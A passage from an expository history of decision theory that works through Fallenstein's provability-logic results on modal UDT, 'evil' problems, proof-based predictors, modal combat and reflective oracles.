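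It is hard to call this version Discrimination in disguise, because Omega treats the two theories alike. Each has the same chance of being the one that Omega simulates. Another commenter suggested viewing the theories as players in a game. With the figures worked out in full, one theory's expected winnings are:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| This theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
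| This theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box is better by $499,000 in either column. When a theory's agents take one box, they each give up the $1,000 in box A, but the expected contents of box B rise by $500,000 for agents of both theories. CDT agents take both boxes because they ignore the link between their choice and the simulated agent's. They free ride on the TDT agents, who take one box, but they would be better off if they took one box too.

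The CDT agent's lead is therefore weak evidence for CDT. Every CDT agent would get $1,000 if Omega simulated only CDT agents, while every TDT agent would get $1,000,000 if it simulated only TDT agents. CDT agents win large sums only when there are TDT agents for Omega to simulate. Still, a newcomer whose own procedure doesn't affect which agents Omega simulates does better with CDT. The CDT program in Dai's three-program example also benefits from the presence of TDT programs, scoring 6 by defecting against them while they cooperate for each other's sake.

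The discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT* produced another test of fairness, under which a problem is unfair to an agent if the most that agent can win is less than the most any agent can win. This test counts Discrimination, Problems 1 and 2, and the version with the coin as unfair. But the test is not neutral, because people disagree about what an agent can win. On Joyce's account, the most Rachel could get was $1,000, which would make Newcomb's problem unfair to her.

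Drnickbone also asked whether agents are more likely to meet Newcomb's problem or these new ones, and one reader thought this mattered more than a definition of fairness. Omega doesn't have to be hostile to TDT in Problem 2 if it samples the agents it simulates from the population it expects to exist in the future. If TDT becomes the usual theory, most of the simulated agents will be TDT agents, and Omega will put the prize in the box they are least likely to choose. Another commenter mentioned a trading program that runs in thousands of nearly identical copies. Each copy does worse if it ignores the others, and a trader with a different program could profit from knowing what all the copies will do.

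In the version with the coin, a TDT agent could eliminate the CDT agent's lead by taking both boxes, which would leave each agent with $1,000. In the follow-up, drnickbone considered a policy of never letting another theory do better, because TDT agents might then come to dominate the population sooner. Here the policy would cost a TDT agent $499,000 and a CDT agent $500,000, so it makes sense only if the later benefits of having fewer CDT agents are worth at least $499,000.

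In Problem 2, TDT agents could lower CDT agents' chance of winning while keeping their own close to 10%. They would make themselves very slightly less likely to take one box than any of the other nine, and would pick out that box by a calculation that Omega can carry out but CDT agents cannot. The CDT agents would see no difference between the boxes, take box 1, and miss the prize about nine times out of ten.

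## What can be proved about the best procedure for fair problems, 2014 to 2015

Drnickbone had argued informally that every decision theory does worse than some rival on a problem that treats everyone alike. In November 2014, Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave exact definitions of "decision theory", "problem" and "treats everyone alike" and used them to prove drnickbone's claim. A day later Fallenstein published a theorem that seems to conflict with this result. It states that for every fair problem, a version of UDT with the right axiom gets the best outcome that any agent could get. Both proofs use provability logic, in which Slepnev had recently rewritten UDT.

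### A logic for reasoning about proofs

Provability logic, called GL after Gödel and Löb, adds the symbol □ to ordinary propositional logic, where □S means "PA proves S". Its formulas combine letters such as p and q using "not", "and" and "if", with ⊤ for a true statement and ⊥ for a false one. So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Logicians have studied GL since the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

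Formulas of GL cannot refer to particular numbers, but GL captures exactly the general rules that provability in PA obeys. Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* explains this with two theorems. By the soundness theorem, if GL proves a formula, then PA proves every statement obtained by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. By the completeness theorem, if PA proves all of those statements, then GL proves the formula. Löb's theorem therefore carries over to GL, and we can show that GL proves a formula by arguing about PA instead.

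A formula without letters is simply true or false, and there is an easy way to find out which. We give it a value at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on, using two rules:

- Within a level, ⊤ is true, ⊥ is false, and "not", "and" and "if" work as usual.
- □S is true at a level exactly when S is true at every lower level.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so every statement that begins with a box is true there. Each formula's value stops changing at some level, and this final value is its real truth value. GL proves a formula exactly when it is true at every level. Adding consistency axioms removes the lowest levels, so PA+n, the theory reached after adding n such axioms, proves a formula exactly when it is true at level n and every level above.

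The levels also make sense of statements that refer to their own provability. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, "FairBot cooperates" is a statement p for which p ↔ □p. Gödel's unprovable sentence is one for which p ↔ ¬□p. We can fill in their values from level 0 upwards:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| p, where p ↔ □p | true | true | true |
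| p, where p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true |

The middle row is true everywhere, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates. The bottom row is the opposite of the top one, so Gödel's sentence is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

Logicians call such a solution a fixed point. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives the general result that if p occurs only inside boxes in φ(p), then p ↔ φ(p) has a solution that doesn't mention p, and there is a procedure for finding it. Any two solutions are provably equivalent. The table suggests why, since a box depends only on lower levels and so each row can be filled in only one way. If p occurs outside a box, there may be no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p. The theorem also covers several statements that refer to each other, which a decision problem needs because the agent reasons about a world that contains the agent.

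### Problems and theories as formulas

Fallenstein represents an agent with m actions as a list of formulas A1, …, Am, where Ai means "the agent takes action i". GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. A world is a similar list U1, …, Un, where Uj means "the agent gets outcome j". The outcomes are numbered from best to worst, and outcomes that the agent likes equally share a number.

A *modal decision problem* is a world with a gap for the agent. Its formulas P1(a), …, Pn(a) contain letters a1, …, am for the actions of whichever agent is playing. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, and let a1 mean taking one box and a2 taking both. The problem consists of four formulas:

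- P1 = ⊥, because nobody gets $1,001,000.
- P2 = a1, because an agent that takes one box gets $1,000,000.
- P3 = a2, because an agent that takes both gets $1,000.
- P4 = ⊥, because nobody gets $0.

A *modal decision theory* describes an agent without specifying the world it acts in. Its formulas T1(u), …, Tm(u) contain letters for the possible outcomes, but only inside boxes, which express provability. The formulas for a problem can also use letters for the agent's actions outside boxes. This difference matches what programs can do. A world program can run the agent and use its output. If the agent also ran the world program, each would keep starting the other and neither would finish, so the agent has to search for proofs about the world instead.

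Putting a theory T into a problem P gives two conditions that must hold together:

A ↔ T(U)

U ↔ P(A).

If we substitute the second into the first, A occurs only inside boxes on the right-hand side, because U occurred only inside boxes there. The fixed-point theorem then gives a solution that is unique up to provable equivalence. Every modal decision theory therefore takes a definite action in every modal decision problem and gets a definite outcome.

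The framework leaves out much of what Dai meant by UDT. It has no probabilities or observations, although one can treat each whole policy as an "action". Its agents can search without limit, so running them would require a halting oracle. These simplifications make every claim about the agents a claim about short formulas.

### When a problem is fair

Fallenstein calls a problem *provably extensional* if GL proves

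(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a ↔ b means "agents a and b take the same action", and P(a) ↔ P(b) means "they get the same outcome". So it is provable that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome, whatever their code. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of an algorithm-invariant problem, but we can now check by calculation whether a problem qualifies. The simplest sufficient condition is that the agent's letters never occur inside a box, and Newcomb's problem as just written meets it.

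Not every modal problem is fair. GL lets us replace a formula with an equivalent one anywhere, even inside a box, but only when GL proves the equivalence. Every modal problem therefore gives the same outcome to two agents that provably act alike, a weaker property much like the one that Barasz and colleagues proved for modal agents. But two agents can act alike without PA being able to prove it, such as the program that always takes one box (⊤) and the one that takes one box unless PA proves a contradiction (¬□⊥). A predictor that rewards only provable one-boxing pays them differently, because □⊤ is true and □¬□⊥ is false, so its problem is not extensional.

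In a fair problem, every agent that takes action i receives the same outcome, f(i), so the problem can be written as an ordinary payoff table. The table may be hard to work out, because the outcomes can depend on a long calculation, including a calculation of what someone else's decision theory would do.

### An evil problem for every theory

Fallenstein's version of drnickbone's construction uses exactly this freedom. Take any modal decision theory T, and suppose that there are at least two actions and two outcomes. In the "evil" problem for T, the world works out which action T would take in this same problem and compares it with the player's action. If the two differ, the player gets the best outcome. If they agree, the player gets the second-best. Writing B for the list of formulas that describes T's action, we have

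P1(a) = ¬(a ↔ B)

P2(a) = (a ↔ B),

and every other Pj is ⊥.

The definition looks circular because B is what T does in a problem that mentions B. Fallenstein gets B from the fixed-point theorem, but we can also find it directly. When T is the player, its action agrees with B, whatever B is. We can therefore prove that the world T faces always yields the second-best outcome, and B is what T does in such a world.

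The proof that no theory does best on every fair problem is now short:

1. The problem is provably extensional. B may contain boxes, but the player's letters occur only outside them.
2. T takes the action that B describes, so it gets the second-best outcome.
3. That action is some particular action i. A program that always takes a different action gets the best outcome.

The winner in step 3 is itself a modal decision theory, and about as simple as one can be. It also has its own evil problem, in which T may well beat it. The theorem rules out a theory that gets the best available outcome on every fair problem, but it doesn't rank these two theories.

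The evil problem does not examine the player's code. Like drnickbone's problems, it refers to one particular theory, but the definition of fairness allows this because the reference is the same for every player.

### How modal UDT loses its own evil problem

Modal UDT is Slepnev's proof-based agent in the form that starts with the best outcome and works downwards. Here it is with the theory it uses left open:

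```
modal_UDT(theory):
    for each outcome j, from best to worst:
        for each action i, in order:
            if theory proves "if I take i, I get outcome j" then return i
    return action 1
```

The formula for Ai is true if, for some outcome j, □(Ai → Uj) is true and □(Ai′ → Uj′) is false for every pair (j′, i′) that the search reaches earlier. A1 is also true if no pair has a proof. This is a modal decision theory because the world's letters occur only inside boxes. The search order serves the same purpose as the chicken rule.

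When modal UDT has two actions, uses PA as its theory, and faces its own evil problem, PA proves that the agent's action agrees with B, and therefore that the agent gets the second-best outcome.

1. It looks for a proof of "if I take action 1, I get the best outcome". Since PA proves that the agent doesn't get the best outcome, such a proof would give a proof that it doesn't take action 1. But the agent would respond by taking action 1, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof.
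2. It looks for a proof of "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome". There is none, for the same reason.
3. It looks for a proof of "if I take action 1, I get the second-best outcome". This is provable, so the agent takes action 1.

The agent gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always returns action 2 gets the best.

PA cannot prove that the agent takes action 1, because it could then also prove that the agent doesn't take action 2, and the search would have stopped at step 2. The levels show how much stronger than PA a theory must be to prove it. At level 0 every box is true, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes action 1. At level 1 a box depends only on level 0, where the agent took action 1 and not action 2. "I don't take action 2" therefore counts as provable, so the second check succeeds and the agent takes action 2. From level 2 upwards, each action has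 occurred at some lower level, so neither of the first two checks succeeds and the agent takes action 1. PA+2 therefore proves that the agent takes action 1, but PA+1 does not.

Calculations like this are easy to get wrong by hand. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Nate Soares extended the FairBot paper's program for modal agents to modal UDT. The program's output soon contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof they found a mistake.

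### A true axiom that makes modal UDT optimal

Fallenstein's positive theorem lets the agent use axioms beyond those of PA. GL's box stands for provability in PA, but GL can also express provability in PA with an added axiom φ if φ is a formula of GL without propositional letters. The stronger theory proves S exactly when PA proves φ → S, which GL writes as □(φ → S). Modal UDT with such an axiom is therefore still a modal decision theory.

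One can prove that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT using PA and φ gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

Fallenstein takes φ to be the payoff table. For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome that a program actually gets if it always takes i. Then φ is the conjunction of the statements, one for each action i, that a program which always takes i gets f(i). Let j be the best outcome in the table and i the lowest-numbered action that leads to it. We need to show that the search stops at this pair and not before.

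**It stops there at the latest.** Suppose, inside the agent's theory, that the agent takes action i. It then acts like the program that always takes i. The problem is provably extensional, so the agent gets the same outcome as that program. By φ, that outcome is j. So the theory proves "if I take i, I get outcome j".

**The search doesn't stop earlier.** Suppose it found an earlier pair, an action i′ with an outcome j′. The agent would take i′, and since PA is sound and φ is true, what the agent has proved is true and it would get j′. If j′ is better than j, this contradicts j being the best outcome anyone can get on this problem. If j′ is the same as j, it contradicts i being the lowest-numbered action that leads to j.

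The problem has to be *provably* fair because, in the first half, the agent itself uses fairness to infer how it would fare from how a constant program fares. The second half requires φ to be true, because an agent with a false axiom could stop at an outcome that looks better but that it will not get.

An agent can have the whole payoff table and still choose badly, so adding the table as an axiom does not give away the answer. In the choice between $5 and $10, for example, PA can prove what each action pays, but an agent without the chicken rule may still take the $5. Modal UDT doesn't make this mistake on fair problems.

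In the evil problem for modal UDT with PA, the table has two entries, that action 1 leads to the second-best outcome and that action 2 leads to the best. Each entry is equivalent to the statement that modal UDT with PA takes action 1 in this problem, which PA cannot prove. An agent that has this statement as an axiom takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. The world still compares the new agent's action with that of the original agent, which lacked the axiom.

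Fallenstein had proved a related theorem earlier in 2014 with Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who was visiting MIRI for two days. That version covered agents that search only proofs up to a certain length, and its proof was more complicated.

### Matching any rival that it can predict

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the FairBot paper, suggested in a comment that the theorem should compare modal UDT with one rival at a time. He reasoned that if UDT can consider a rival's choice, it should be able to do at least as well as that rival on any fair problem. Fallenstein proved this in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*.

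Let T be any modal decision theory, and suppose it takes action i and gets outcome j on some provably extensional problem. If φ is a true axiom from which modal UDT's theory can prove both facts, then modal UDT with φ gets outcome j or a better one on that problem.

The proof again follows the search. The theory proves that T acts like the program that always takes i, and that T gets j. By extensionality, any agent that takes i gets j, so the theory proves "if I take i, I get j". If the search reaches this pair, the agent takes i and gets j, as T does. If the search stops earlier, it stops at an outcome at least as good, and the agent gets that outcome because the theory is sound.

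The agent only needs to be able to prove what T did and how well that went. It doesn't have to imitate T's reasoning or even know what kind of reasoning it was. The earlier theorem is now the special case where T is the program that always takes the best action. PA can already prove what that program does, so φ only has to state the outcome, and a single entry of the payoff table is enough.

### Consistency axioms instead of payoff tables

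The axiom used so far depends on the problem, and writing it down requires knowing at least part of the payoff table. A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, also an author of the FairBot paper, with removing this requirement. The statement that a certain constant program gets a certain outcome is a formula without letters. Any such formula keeps its final value from some level n onwards, so PA+n either proves or refutes it. This result appears in a textbook by the logician George Boolos. So for every provably extensional problem there is a number n such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome if it uses PA+k for any k ≥ n. The same holds for the comparison with a rival, because statements about the rival's action and outcome are also formulas without letters.

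The maximum depth at which boxes are nested gives an upper limit on the n required, because the value of a formula without letters stops changing once the level reaches that depth. A designer who can see the problem written out can therefore choose a large enough n without solving it.

Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for a modal UDT that applies the chicken rule as a separate step. The result doesn't depend on searching from the best outcome downwards.

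### One problem, one proof system

Every theory falls short on some fair problem, but for any given fair problem, some version of modal UDT does as well as possible. The two theorems are compatible because the version that does best can vary with the problem. Versions with different axioms are different theories, so each has its own evil problem.

With two actions, the level-by-level calculation gives the results of modal UDT with PA, PA+1 and so on against the evil problems for the first three of these agents:

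| Player | Evil problem for PA | Evil problem for PA+1 | Evil problem for PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT with PA | second-best | second-best | second-best |
| Modal UDT with PA+1 | best | second-best | second-best |
| Modal UDT with PA+2 | best | best | second-best |
| Modal UDT with PA+3 | best | best | best |
| Always take action 2 | best | best | best |

In all three problems, action 1 leads to the second-best outcome and action 2 to the best. They differ only in how strong a theory the agent needs to find this out. In general, modal UDT with PA+k wins on the evil problem for PA+j exactly when k is greater than j.

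The entry for PA+1 in the first column is a little surprising, because PA+1 cannot prove that the agent with PA takes action 1. But it only needs to prove "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome". The search in PA+1 ignores level 0, so at levels 0 and 1 there is no lower level to check. Every check therefore succeeds there, and the agent with PA+1 takes action 1. If it takes action 2, it must be at level 2 or above, where the agent with PA takes action 1. So PA+1 proves the statement, and the agent acts on it.

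A program can list all the consistency axioms, and together they settle every formula of GL without sentence letters. An agent that used them all would get the best possible outcome on every provably fair problem that Fallenstein's framework can express. But the framework cannot express the agent itself, because a box there always means provability in PA and each decision theory has only finitely many boxes. A language rich enough to describe the agent can also express its evil problem.

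### Does the rival win only by thinking longer?

Christiano was not convinced that evil problems reveal a fault in UDT. He first noted that an agent can protect itself by tossing a coin to choose its action, if the outcome of the toss is hidden from the world. With two actions and a fair coin, the agent gets the best outcome half the time, and so does everyone else. Fallenstein replied that drnickbone's ten-box problem already defeats an agent that chooses at random.

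Christiano then objected that such problems rely on a computational trick. To win, the CDT agent has to think for longer than the UDT agent, because it must work out what the UDT agent will do. An agent that thinks for longer will unsurprisingly do better sometimes, and nobody would expect UDT with ten years to think to match CDT with eleven. The UDT agent could do equally well if someone told it what the CDT agent had decided, so the CDT agent has more knowledge but is not wiser.

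Fallenstein's agents have no time limits, but the strength of their axioms plays a similar role, and the table supports Christiano's reading. An agent with stronger axioms beats a weaker one on the weaker one's evil problem, although both otherwise follow the same decision theory. Losing such a problem is therefore poor evidence against the theory. The theorem about rivals shows that, for a given problem, the right kind of information lets the losing agent do as well as its rival.

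The bottom row of the table fits the objection less well, because the program that always takes action 2 wins every time without doing any reasoning. One can answer that whoever chose this program either did the reasoning beforehand or was lucky, since the same program would lose every problem in which action 1 was better. This answer seems right, but it changes what we are comparing. The payoff goes to the program that plays, however it got its code, so a standard based only on payoffs cannot account for who did the reasoning.

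Telling the agent what its rival decided also doesn't always help. Christiano himself soon described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the probability that box B is full equals the probability that a UDT agent takes one box after learning that the CDT agent takes both. If the UDT agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. If it copies the CDT agent, box B is empty and each gets $1,000. The UDT agent cannot get $1,001,000 even though it knows its rival's choice.

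This is consistent with the theorem about rivals, which requires that the agent can prove the rival's *outcome* as well as its action from a true axiom. No true axiom makes that possible here. If the UDT agent could prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, it would take both. The simulated agent has the same information and would do the same, so box B would be empty and the axiom would be false. Christiano's defence therefore works when the problem stays the same as the agent learns more, but not when the world simulates the agent together with whatever it has learned.

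Fallenstein gave a different reason not to worry too much about evil problems. Both theorems judge an agent by imagining a different agent in its place. One can instead ask how the same agent would have fared if it had chosen differently. If an agent had returned the other action in its own evil problem, it would still have matched the world's calculation of what it does, and would still have got the second-best outcome. The agent therefore made no mistake by that test. A one-boxer can defend the TDT agent in drnickbone's Problem 1 in the same way.

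## When the reward depends on what can be proved about the agent, 2015

Fallenstein's optimality theorems cover worlds that run the agent and respond to the action it returns. A world can also predict the action by searching for a proof, as FairBot does with its opponents. It may then reward two agents differently even though they act alike, so it isn't provably fair and the theorems don't apply to it. In 2015 LaVictoire described two very simple worlds of this kind, which he had worked out with Marcello Herreshoff. Each is easy to win on its own, but no modal decision theory wins both.

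### Two worlds that pay for a proof

The agent has two actions, a and b, and each world either pays it or doesn't.

- World 1 pays if PA proves that the agent does a.
- World 2 pays if PA proves that the agent does b.

In symbols, world 1 rewards the agent exactly when □a is true, and world 2 does so exactly when □b is true. A program that always returns a is rewarded in world 1, because PA can prove that it returns a. Likewise, a program that always returns b is rewarded in world 2. A decision theory that returns a in world 1 and b in world 2 would be better. Nothing seems to prevent this, since the agent faces one world at a time and can search for proofs about it.

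The obstacle is the lemma that if PA is inconsistent, a modal decision theory does the same thing in both worlds. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so every box would be true. A modal decision theory refers to the world only inside boxes, so no difference between the worlds could then affect its action. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves the lemma.

Now suppose that some modal decision theory T wins both worlds.

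1. World 1 pays T, so PA proves that T does a there. World 2 pays T, so PA proves that T does b there.
2. PA therefore proves that T acts differently in the two worlds.
3. By the lemma, PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, T acts the same in both.
4. Together these give a proof in PA that PA is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA has no such proof. Since PA is consistent, T cannot exist.

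The theorem doesn't cover every program. A program can win in both worlds by comparing the world's text with the text of world 1, then doing a if they match and b if they don't. PA can check the comparison, so it proves what the program does in each case. But such a program works only for worlds its author listed in advance. If someone adds a comment to the text of world 1, the program does b and gets nothing.

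### Calculating over a chain of models

The levels from Fallenstein's framework show the world in which modal UDT loses. Each level stands for a kind of model of PA. At level 0, PA is inconsistent, so everything counts as provable. At level n, PA+n is inconsistent but the weaker theories in the sequence are not. As before, a statement's real truth value is the one it settles on as the level rises.

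The chain of levels is infinite, but we need only a few of them. □S is true at a level only if S holds at every lower level, so once S fails at one level, □S is false at all higher levels. Each box can therefore change only once, from true to false. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this fact to show that every modal agent's move eventually stops changing. Here, we can stop once two neighbouring levels agree on every box, because all higher levels will then agree with them too.

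Modal UDT, the agent that searches for the best provable outcome, makes four checks in each world in the order of the columns below and acts on the first one that succeeds. Action a comes first in its list.

| World and level | □(a → paid) | □(b → paid) | □(a → unpaid) | □(b → unpaid) | Action | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, level 0 | true | true | true | true | a | yes |
| World 1, level 1 and above | true | true | false | true | a | yes |
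| World 2, level 0 | true | true | true | true | a | yes |
| World 2, level 1 | true | true | false | true | a | no |
| World 2, level 2 | false | true | false | true | b | no |
| World 2, level 3 and above | false | false | false | true | b | no |

**World 1.** At level 0 every box is true, so the agent's first check succeeds and it does a. □a is also true, so the world pays. At level 1 the first check succeeds again, because the agent did a and got paid at level 0, so "if a, then paid" held there. □a is still true, so the world pays again, and the same happens at every later level.

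In world 2, level 0 is the same as in world 1, because every boxed statement is true there. At level 1 the first check still succeeds, since the agent did a at level 0 and got the reward. But the world now gives the reward only if the agent did b at level 0, so the agent gets no reward at level 1.

At level 2 in World 2, the first check fails because the agent did a at level 1 without getting paid. The agent has not done b at any lower level, so "if b, then paid" has held at all of them because its premise was false. The second check therefore succeeds, and the agent does b. The world doesn't pay because the agent did a at the lower levels.

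In World 2, at level 3 and above, the second check fails because the agent did b at level 2 without getting the reward. The third check fails because the agent did a at level 0 and got the reward. The fourth succeeds, and the agent continues to do b.

So in world 2 the agent does b, the action the world is supposed to reward, and gets nothing. PA can't prove that the agent does b, because there are models of PA in which it does a. PA+2 can prove it, but world 2 uses PA. If b came first in the agent's list, the agent would win world 2 and lose world 1 in the same way.

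### Running an agent and predicting it

If world 2 instead ran the agent and rewarded it for returning b, modal UDT would return b and get the reward. The outcome in a world that runs the agent depends only on the action in the bottom row of the table, while the outcome in a world that looks for a proof depends on the whole column, including what the agent does in models where PA is inconsistent.

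Constant programs do well in such a world because their column never changes. Modal UDT's column changes because it chooses b only after its search for a reason to do a has failed. PA can verify that a search succeeded by checking the proof it found, but it can't verify that an unlimited search of PA proofs failed, because that would prove its own consistency. In world 1 the agent acts on a search that succeeds, so PA can prove what it does.

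A flexible agent has to give up on some options before it takes others, and a predictor that looks for proofs can't always prove what such an agent will do. Short code doesn't avoid the problem, because even the one-line program that takes one box unless PA proves 0 = 1 relies on a failed search, and it fared just as badly with this kind of predictor. The predictor here can examine every proof in PA but lacks an axiom it needs to predict the agent, whereas the predictor in the agent-simulates-predictor problem lacked computing power.

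The loss can be large in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills box B if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent takes one box. Modal UDT lists "one box" first and chooses it by default if every check fails.

| Level | Successful check | Agent takes | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all of them | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | both → $1,001,000 | both | full | $1,001,000 |
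| 2 | both → $1,001,000 | both | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box → $1,000,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | one box | empty | $0 |

The agent takes one box and finds it empty. If its default action were to take both boxes, it would get $1,000, while a program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Fallenstein and Soares had analyzed this problem incorrectly in a whiteboard proof, and their program corrected the mistake by showing that modal UDT takes its default action.

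### Obstacles in tournaments

The pair of worlds has a counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma. World 1 corresponds to FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. World 2 corresponds to a reversed FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent *defects*. A modal agent gets cooperation from FairBot only if it cooperates with it at every level, and from the reversed program only if it defects against it at every level. It can't get cooperation from both, because it makes the same move against both at level 0. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, PrudentBot gets 2 against FairBot and 1 against the reversed program, while DefectBot gets 1 and 3.

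A program that rewards provable defection is a strange opponent, like TrollBot, which rewards provable cooperation with DefectBot. Other strange opponents respond to a feature of the agent's code that is unrelated to how the agent plays. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes two programs that cooperate with everyone except an opponent with one particular source text. It would be reasonable to exclude such opponents when judging an agent if there were a principled way to identify them.

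That would not remove every obstacle, because some opponents are merely cautious. Barasz and colleagues left out, because of its length, their proof that a modal agent which defects against DefectBot can't reach mutual cooperation with the cautious FairBot, which searches PA+K and requires it to be consistent, once K is large enough. The chain gives a short argument:

1. The cautious FairBot defects at levels 0 to K, because PA+K is inconsistent there.
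2. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from level n onwards, and let K be at least n. At level K, X's move depends only on lower levels, where the cautious FairBot and DefectBot have behaved identically. So X defects at level K.
3. PA+K proves only what holds at level K and every level above. It therefore doesn't prove that X cooperates, and the cautious FairBot defects.

CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against every cautious FairBot. An agent careful enough to defect against DefectBot does worse than CooperateBot because it can't tell a slow cooperator from a defector in time.

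An agent can lose simply because its opponent plays well. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that for any finite set of modal agents, some modal agent beats them all at this game. At each level, the winning agent plays the move that beats its opponent's move at the previous level. Every opponent eventually settles on one move, and from then on the opponent loses. To count as a modal agent, the winning agent must stop looking at new levels at some point, but with a finite set of opponents, that point can come after they have all settled.

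### Stronger axioms

The consistency axioms discussed in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* can't help modal UDT win both of LaVictoire and Herreshoff's worlds, because modal UDT with any of these axioms is still a modal decision theory.

We could instead strengthen the worlds by having each look for a proof in PA+M. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* thought that this would let one decision theory win in both worlds. More generally, the commenter conjectured that with N actions and one world rewarding each action, a single theory can win in every world if and only if M is at least N − 1.

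For modal decision theories this is wrong. PA+M ignores the levels below M, so both worlds pay automatically at every level up to M. A theory's action at level M depends only on the outcomes at lower levels, which are the same in both worlds, so it does the same thing in both at level M. But world 1 pays only if the theory does a at level M and every level above, and world 2 only if it does b there. So it can't win both, however large M is. (The suggestion does work for agents that can also search for proofs about the world's text. An agent that does b because it found no proof that it is in world 1 is predictable in PA+1.)

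A predictor does remove the difficulty if it uses the theory from Taylor's version of agent simulates predictor. That theory is PA plus every true statement of the form "all numbers n have property F". Modal UDT's action depends on which of its proof searches succeed. PA can verify any success, and when a search fails, the statement that it fails has that form, so it is an axiom of the predictor's theory. PA can therefore prove that this predictor will prove whatever the agent does.

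- In world 1, PA proves "if a, then paid", so the agent does a and gets paid.
- In world 2, PA can't prove "if a, then paid". The agent would act on such a proof and do a, and the predictor, which proves only truths, would not prove that it does b. PA does prove "if b, then paid", so the agent does b and gets paid.

With this predictor, forecasting the agent is as good as running it, although no program can list the predictor's axioms.

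### Chance and probabilistic predictors

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a and b wins neither world if PA can't prove how the coin will land. It could instead toss the coin beforehand to choose which modal decision theory to run. Each theory wins at most one of the worlds, so the agent's chances of winning world 1 and world 2 add up to at most 1. Choosing between the two constant programs with a fair coin gives it a 50% chance of winning in each world. This protects it from losing for certain in one world, but is no better on average than always returning a.

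Randomisation helps more in matching pennies. If modal agents may randomise their moves, each can play heads with probability 1/2 regardless of what it proves, and neither player can gain by switching to another agent.

A predictor that uses probabilities instead of proofs avoids the theorem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an imaginary device that reports whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same device. The device's answer is correct whenever the probability differs from p, and may be random when the two are equal. Allowing random answers prevents paradoxes. For example, a program that queries the device about whether it is more likely than not to return 1, and then does the opposite, returns 1 exactly half the time.

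Suppose world 1 pays if the oracle reports that the agent is more likely than not to take action a, and world 2 pays if it reports the same about action b. An agent that takes action a in world 1 and action b in world 2 then gets paid in both, however it reached its decisions. The payment no longer depends on what the agent would do if PA were inconsistent.

The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues build with this oracle still have no reason to earn the payment, because they use CDT. Such an agent holds the oracle's forecast fixed when it compares actions, so a and b look equally good to it, and it gets paid only if the oracle happens to break the tie the right way. When these agents play each other, they reach a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect. The oracle makes the prediction accurate, but the agent still needs a decision theory that takes the prediction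 into account. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) still uses the device for games, with all players sharing a reflective oracle so that they can reason about each other without an infinite regress.

A world could instead give the reward when a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, gives the rewarded action a probability of at least, say, 95%. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) presents logical inductors as a way for an agent to have some confidence about what another program will do before finding a proof. This would help with actions that are provable but take a long time to prove. If PA never settles what the agent does, as with modal UDT in world 2, the probability is not guaranteed to reach the threshold. A commenter on the post about modal combat in other games already considered modal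 agents less promising than logical inductors for studying decision theory.

### Predictors that stop searching

A real predictor can check only proofs up to some length k. If its search fails, that failure is provable in PA by listing and checking every proof up to that length, but the resulting proof may be much longer than k. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) left open whether PrudentBot has a version with limited searches. The unlimited PrudentBot uses PA+1 to prove that a search in PA fails. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a version with limited searches has no stronger system to move to and can only raise the length limit.

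They also show that a predictor can't always confirm that a search has failed using a proof within that search's own length limit. Consider a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy, and that cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proof would be wrong. A sound system therefore has no such proof, the search fails, and the program defects. If every failed search could be confirmed within k symbols, there would be a proof of at most k symbols that this program defects, which is impossible.

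Nobody knows how much longer the confirmation must be. The central case is the statement that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. The shortest proof of this statement has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but it is unknown whether about n symbols are enough.

This leaves the result of some simple games undecided. Duclaux and colleagues pair a FairBot that has limit k with one of the programs that punish a single source text. That program searches for a proof that its opponent has the forbidden text, finds none, and cooperates. FairBot cooperates in return if and only if it can prove, within k symbols, that the other program's search fails. Otherwise it defects against a program that cooperates with it, although it would have cooperated with the one-line program that always cooperates.

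## Whether higher winnings show a better decision theory, 2017 to 2026

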